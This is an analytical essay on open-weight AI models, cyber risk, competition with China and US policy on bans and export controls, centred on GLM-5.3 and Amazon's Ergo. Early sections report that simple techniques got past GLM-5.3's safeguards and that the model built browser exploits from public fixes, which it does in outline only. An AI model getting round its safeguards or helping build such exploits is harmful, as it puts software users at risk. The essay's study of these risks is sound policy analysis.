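Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that critics raised the usual objection about downloadable weights. On September 29 Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same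 techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but said it could also help defenders.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, a post on a web host's blog, reports the comparison behind the alarm, in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Outside checks matter because Anthropic sells the closed alternative. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reported in late October that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an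 openly available model, though it was behind the leading systems.

### "More or less fine"

On October 6, in a post called *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken*, Lambert presented GLM-5.3 as evidence against the pessimists. He wrote that it had "by all measures" reached the level of Mythos, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself with open weights in April, he argued, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected such a leak to be bad for society and to clearly increase incidents, but thought it would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

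GLM-5.3 is a poor guide to what an open release of Mythos in April would have done, mainly because defenders had a head start by the time GLM-5.3 came out. According to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software by the end of September. An open release in April would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. We would hope for a quiet September if the head start had worked, so a quiet September can't show that the head start was unnecessary.

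GLM-5.3 may also not be as strong as Mythos. The two perform similarly on Anthropic's exploit test, but Epoch's gap of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. And a month is a short time for criminals to learn and use a new tool and for someone to notice.

People online gave the name "Black October" to the run of critical vulnerability disclosures that followed, which included PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, the software development platform. On the October 25 podcast, Lambert and Brand asked whether they had been wrong. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert answered that he mostly kept to his October 6 position but was "nervous about it", and noted that he is not a cyber expert. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the whole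 industry handles software, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. He suggested that people already prepared for turbulence might call it fine, but that the word understated the change for everyone else.

Lambert also went back to check what the pessimists had said. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", the claim Lambert was attacking. Anthropic had written only that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert now thought was more reasonable. He answered the complaint that safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster by saying that what counts is how people hear a warning. That is a fair criticism of the impression the warnings made in Washington. But it weakens the earlier claim that the other side had made a falsifiable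 prediction, because a month without catastrophe doesn't refute "could be severe".

### What Epoch's study adds

Lambert's main technical defense on October 30 was that finding a flaw is only one of several steps that have to succeed before an attack hurts anyone. He took his example from a new Epoch AI study, summarized in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

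The study tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser in the time between Mozilla publishing a security fix and users receiving it. The team imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources and allowed the model only information that was public at the time of each release. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack let a malicious web page read files from a visitor's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies providing access to GLM-5.3 blocked the work.

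The attack needs a victim who visits the page, so Lambert is right that more steps remain. But the model had done the steps that used to take an expert, for a tenth of the daily cost he had cited in April as a barrier. The study's other figures support him better. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and about as much again on Google's Chrome without success. A real beginner would have struggled to get that far, but once someone has built such a setup, others can copy it.

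Ament and colleagues reported an unpublished flaw that the recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27. They advise software makers to get fixes to users faster, and make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. Their advice is close to Lambert's view that people are good at "muddling through", provided they do it quickly enough.

### Did open weights do any of the damage?

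The October disclosures are evidence that people found many serious flaws, not that those flaws caused damage. Some of the findings are good news, since each flaw that a defender finds and fixes leaves one fewer for attackers. Lambert reads reports of overstretched security teams as "the system working". The reports could equally mean that the system is close to its limit, and a count of vulnerabilities isn't enough to determine which.

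There was also some apparent harm. The developers of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to language models, published a report on an October 21 security incident. Near the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert mentions Binance but gives it little weight, because the crypto industry had a long history of large thefts before these models existed. The podcast notes link to an update on PHP2Shell with the words "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

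There is even less evidence connecting any of this to open weights. Blanco, relying on Lambert, reports no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 as of October 6, and Lambert doesn't trace any of the later incidents to an open model. Closed models were also finding many vulnerabilities, so they may account for much of the surge. But the lack of attribution is weak evidence of safety, because Z.ai has no logs or accounts to check when attackers run downloaded weights. Harm from open models would be undercounted even if it were common, which makes Lambert's test easier to pass than it looks.

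The questions Lambert asked in April are a better test. He asked whether open models were keeping up on cybersecurity at a lag of six to nine months, and how much Mythos and Glasswing had helped defense. If the models were keeping up and the defensive benefit was weak, he wanted to know how to monitor the dangerous abilities of open-weight models and, if needed, "try to regulate" them. Epoch's figure of six to seven months is within that range, so the models are keeping up. Glasswing's partners found 10,000 vulnerabilities, which partly answers the second question, but that figure comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found rather than attacks prevented.

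## Is competition with China a good reason to open frontier models?

Lambert's competitiveness argument for ATOM is that China is winning the contest over whose open models the world builds on. The usual worry about arguments like this is that they encourage a race. If officials in Washington see AI as a fight for supremacy, they have a reason to excuse American companies from slow safety tests, and officials in Beijing can reason the same way about Chinese companies. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, warns that a preoccupation with "open-source AI as national power" could feed a reckless arms race. It adds that neglecting safety would weaken the US strategically, because models have to be reliable in critical moments.

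Some members of Congress already talk this way. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. In its foreword, the two chairmen describe America as racing to build superintelligence while Beijing closes the gap with stolen intelligence. The foreword is evidence of the rhetoric, but it isn't evidence that any company has cut a safety test because of it.

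Publishing weights could also speed up the race more directly, because Chinese developers can download an American model and then study its design, fine-tune it, or train their own models on its output, which is called distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts to prevent distillation of its closed models, and that the company says it has cut the reasoning outsiders can extract by 90 to 99 percent. A developer that publishes its weights gives up these defenses. How much this helps Chinese labs depends on whether the American model is better than what they already have. For most of ATOM's existence, American open models haven't been better, and American companies have been building on Chinese ones instead.

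### Ball's argument about investment

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, made nearly the opposite complaint in July 2026. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes him calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. A company that spends billions on training has to earn the money back by charging for access, which is hard if something nearly as good is free a few months later. Investors who expect this will put in less, and the frontier will advance more slowly. Ball regards this as a drawback, though someone who wants AI to slow down might see it as the best thing about open weights.

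Truth on the Market replied that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Some of the lost investment would probably go elsewhere, since free models increase demand for chips, hosting and software built on them. But Ball and Lambert partly agree. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation from earlier in 2026, Ball called open weights an "insurance policy" against government control of AI, and both men thought a world of fully commoditized models would be bleak.

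Ball's claim and the racing objection could both be true, because Ball is talking about how much money companies put into frontier models and the objection is about how carefully they spend it. A lab that expects a free competing model in six months has less to gain from training its next model, but more reason to rush the current one to market.

To decide between them, we would want to know whether closed labs raised less money or cut their prices after strong open releases, and whether they then tested their next models for less time. We would also want to know whether Chinese models improved faster after an American company published good weights. There is little evidence so far. In the conversation with Ball, Lambert guessed that the leading American companies were spending about ten times as much as the Chinese labs for a slightly better model. If so, free Chinese models hadn't stopped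 the spending, though it might have been higher without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At least one closed lab can therefore slow down a little with open competitors close behind it.

### Would Chinese labs release anyway?

A common answer to all the safety objections is that American restraint achieves little because attackers can use a Chinese model instead. Another author argues in Just Security that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would steer the world toward Chinese models.

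Some evidence supports this. The House committees cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That attacker didn't need an American open model. But the argument works only for abilities that Chinese labs have already released or soon will, so timing matters a great deal.

Suppose a closed American model gains a dangerous ability in January, and Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by seven months. Anyone can then download the ability in August. An American open model that also trails by seven months would add little access for attackers, but one that trails by only four would give them the ability in May, three months earlier. If defenders need five months to prepare, they would be ready in June, two months before the Chinese release but one month after the May release.

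Defenders would also get the open model in May, which might help them prepare faster, but a program like Glasswing could do that without a public release.

The seven-month lag could also change. If a chip shortage stretched it to ten months, an American open model released at seven months would no longer add little, because it would give people access three months earlier than the Chinese release. Chinese labs might also shorten the lag by distilling a strong American open model. Beijing could stop the releases altogether, and the House committees write that it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The claim that China will release anyway is therefore a forecast about companies and officials who respond to what Americans do.

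The committees also argue that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example is GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found comparable to a model it had announced five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the stronger reason for concern is that a six-month lag may never have been safe.

Lambert makes the best version of the argument in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026). He writes that only a global agreement on AI risk could put a ceiling on open models, and that "we aren't close to" one. This is a good objection to a US-only ban, but a weaker reason for an American lab to publish a better model than any Chinese lab has, since doing so would make it harder to ask for that agreement.

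### The fight over a ban

People who feared a ban on open weights often pointed to two bills, and neither was moving in 2026. One was the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the President require licenses to export AI systems that threaten national security, according to its entry in ETO AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws. Its sponsor, Michael McCaul, said in a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The ACLU (2024) objected on free-speech grounds that the bill's definition of covered systems was much broader than that, because the dangers it listed, such as weapons and offensive cyber operations, were only examples. The ACLU had a point about the wording, but the bill is now defunct.

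Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), is harsher. It would ban the import of any AI technology developed in China and the export of AI technology to China, with criminal penalties for willful violations. Neither ban makes an exception for published models, so the import ban would plainly cover Qwen and DeepSeek. A court would have to decide whether an American lab "exports" its weights by posting them where people in China can download them, but the lab would face a real legal risk. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could hurt the American technical lead it was meant to protect. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee in January 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

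In 2026, the executive branch caused most of the alarm about possible restrictions on open models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its most advanced models. Days later, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argued that open models might be next. They wrote that American startups use Chinese models because closed American ones cost too much, so the government should support open models at home. Restricting open models, they argued, would push the rest of the world toward Chinese ones. On safety, they conceded only that open models that may reach frontier capabilities are "worth monitoring."

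Lambert's July 12 post was much gloomier. He thought the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model meaningfully above roughly GLM-5.2's level. He expected models to cross that line and support for a ban to build within six months. To avoid this outcome, he suggested that an American company release a comparable open model, so that the debate would no longer be only about China. Until then, he wanted everyone outside the frontier labs to form a coalition.

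For a few weeks he seemed to be right. The industry letter of July 24 came four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Lawfare counts more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

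The White House then took the opposite approach to American models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on August 5 that the administration's plan for testing advanced models before release would exempt open ones. Citing American press reports, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the framework is voluntary and covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, though officials could review an open model later if its abilities jumped. This is backwards for safety, because an open release, unlike a closed one, can't be undone. A sensible middle position, published in Tech Policy Press, is that banning open models would be a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

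Congress has focused on keeping Chinese models out of government. Zhou describes two such measures, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a broader draft bill in September.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Could it stop an American open release? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Exports of AI systems that threaten national security | Possibly, though its sponsor said no | Defunct |
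| Hawley's bill | Imports of Chinese AI and exports of AI to China | Possibly | Sent to committee, January 2025 |
| Senate draft | Models that the government judges unsafe | Yes, if it covers open models | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of Chinese models and software built on them | No | Introduced, October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defense bill | Defense Department use of listed Chinese models and their derivatives | No | Proposed, October 2026 |

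The last two would probably help ATOM. The defense bill counts a model as a derivative if it was fine-tuned or distilled from a listed Chinese one, so a contractor that builds on Qwen would need a different base model. That would create paying customers for American open models without restricting what anyone can release.

Other politicians want to promote American open models directly. A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on September 1. The bill directs the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The first group of recommendations in the November House report is titled "Build the American Alternative", which matches ATOM's goal. The committees were worried about dependence on Chinese models, which they compared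 to the Huawei equipment that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace.

With about five weeks left, Lambert's forecast has not come true. GLM-5.3 passed the threshold he set in August, and in mid-October Zhou found no general ban on Chinese open models. Lambert's warning may have helped prevent what he predicted, since within two weeks the industry formed something like the coalition he asked for. But the companies had their own reasons for forming it.

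### What can export controls reach?

The June order worked, though bluntly, because Anthropic controlled the servers. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Nobody could switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

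The government could require American labs to get a license before publishing a model's weights, but it has avoided this so far. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, points out that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights covered certain closed models but excluded published ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later. Licensing would be hard to combine with openness, because the developer would have to know who was downloading the model. It would also bind only American labs, so Alibaba and Z.ai could still publish.

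Chip controls restrict the Chinese labs instead. These labs had been renting advanced chips abroad, but a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (November 2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

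This complicates the case for ATOM. If the chip rule works, it will be easier for American open models to take the lead, but "China will release it anyway" will be a weaker reason to release them.

### Do advocates of openness agree with the national framing?

Many supporters of open models, including Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, tie openness to national leadership. The industry letter that Nvidia published is titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It opens with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military, but it doesn't mention China directly. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter, he wrote that open models "enable sovereignty", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Sovereignty appeals to every country that doesn't want to depend on others, including on the US.

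Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, is skeptical of nearly everyone's motives. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none of them is strong enough to design its own chips, while open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Artzi says he has an interest too, since open models are "a lifeline for academic research". These interests don't always predict a company's position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined the letter even though they offer mostly closed models.

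Artzi's more useful point is that volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, the closed companies are paying part of the cost of open models. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy covers some of the rest, but thinks outsiders can't tell how much. Lambert, who wants more open models, told Ball that the most likely way to fund another lab like Ai2 was "befriending a billionaire".

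Artzi supports openness for the sake of a greater variety of models, less concentrated power, more privacy and better research, which have little to do with competition between countries. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny. According to Ball, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun expects a global consortium to build open models because AI will be too important for one country to own. Ball and Lambert both doubt that the result would be good, and Lambert worries most about the quality of the models. But a consortium would meet most of ATOM's research goals without anyone needing to beat China.

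Another complaint is that weights alone aren't open source, and none of the releases in Mozilla's survey met the stricter standard. Lambert usually distinguishes open weights from open source, but he and Xu blur the two in their op-ed. They defend open models with the saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which is about code that people can read. Nobody can read a trillion weights line by line, so the comparison with Linux overstates the benefits of open weights.

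### Have American companies now done what ATOM asked?

The American releases of late 2026 come fairly close to Chinese models in performance. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert calls it the best American open-weight model in a while and puts it at about 38 points on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks. He puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much bigger Chinese model, in the low 40s and, less certainly, GLM-5.3 in the low 30s. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines announced in November, performs at about the level of GLM-5.3. Reflection AI, a startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

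Meta is mostly absent from this revival. In July Lambert urged it to release a strong open model again, though he had "less faith" in its new leadership. The American open models he and Brand listed in December came from Amazon, Thinking Machines, Nvidia and Reflection.

ATOM's August 2025 essay called for American labs to have the best open models in the world within 6 to 12 months. They missed that deadline, and Ergo still trails Kimi a few months later. But the campaign also wanted several well-equipped American labs building large open models, and there are now at least four. Lambert doesn't claim credit for this. He says Ergo "totally came out of nowhere" and attributes it to demand from Amazon's customers, who want a good model they control and worry about depending on China.

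The new models do much less for openness. Amazon and Thinking Machines have not disclosed their training data, which rules out research that depends on it. Ergo also has a revenue-sharing license, a type Brand says is increasingly common, and this makes it less attractive to the startups that ATOM wanted to win back from Qwen. Some Chinese labs are tightening their terms too. The House committees report that new Chinese licenses require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Ergo's acceptable-use policy gives Amazon grounds to sue customers who violate it, but it won't prevent criminals from misusing the model.

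In his more modest July 2025 plan, Lambert called for fully open models in 2027 that match the best models of 2025. Ergo is probably more capable than those 2025 models, but it isn't fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron models are closer to fully open.

Ergo probably adds little for attackers as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger, as in the example where both countries' models trail by seven months. A general index is only a rough guide to which model would help attackers more, because a model can be better at hacking or biology than its overall score suggests.

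The American releases may not continue. Lambert says a crucial question is whether revenue sharing earns these companies enough to keep going. Amazon shut down its AGI lab in July, less than five months before releasing Ergo.
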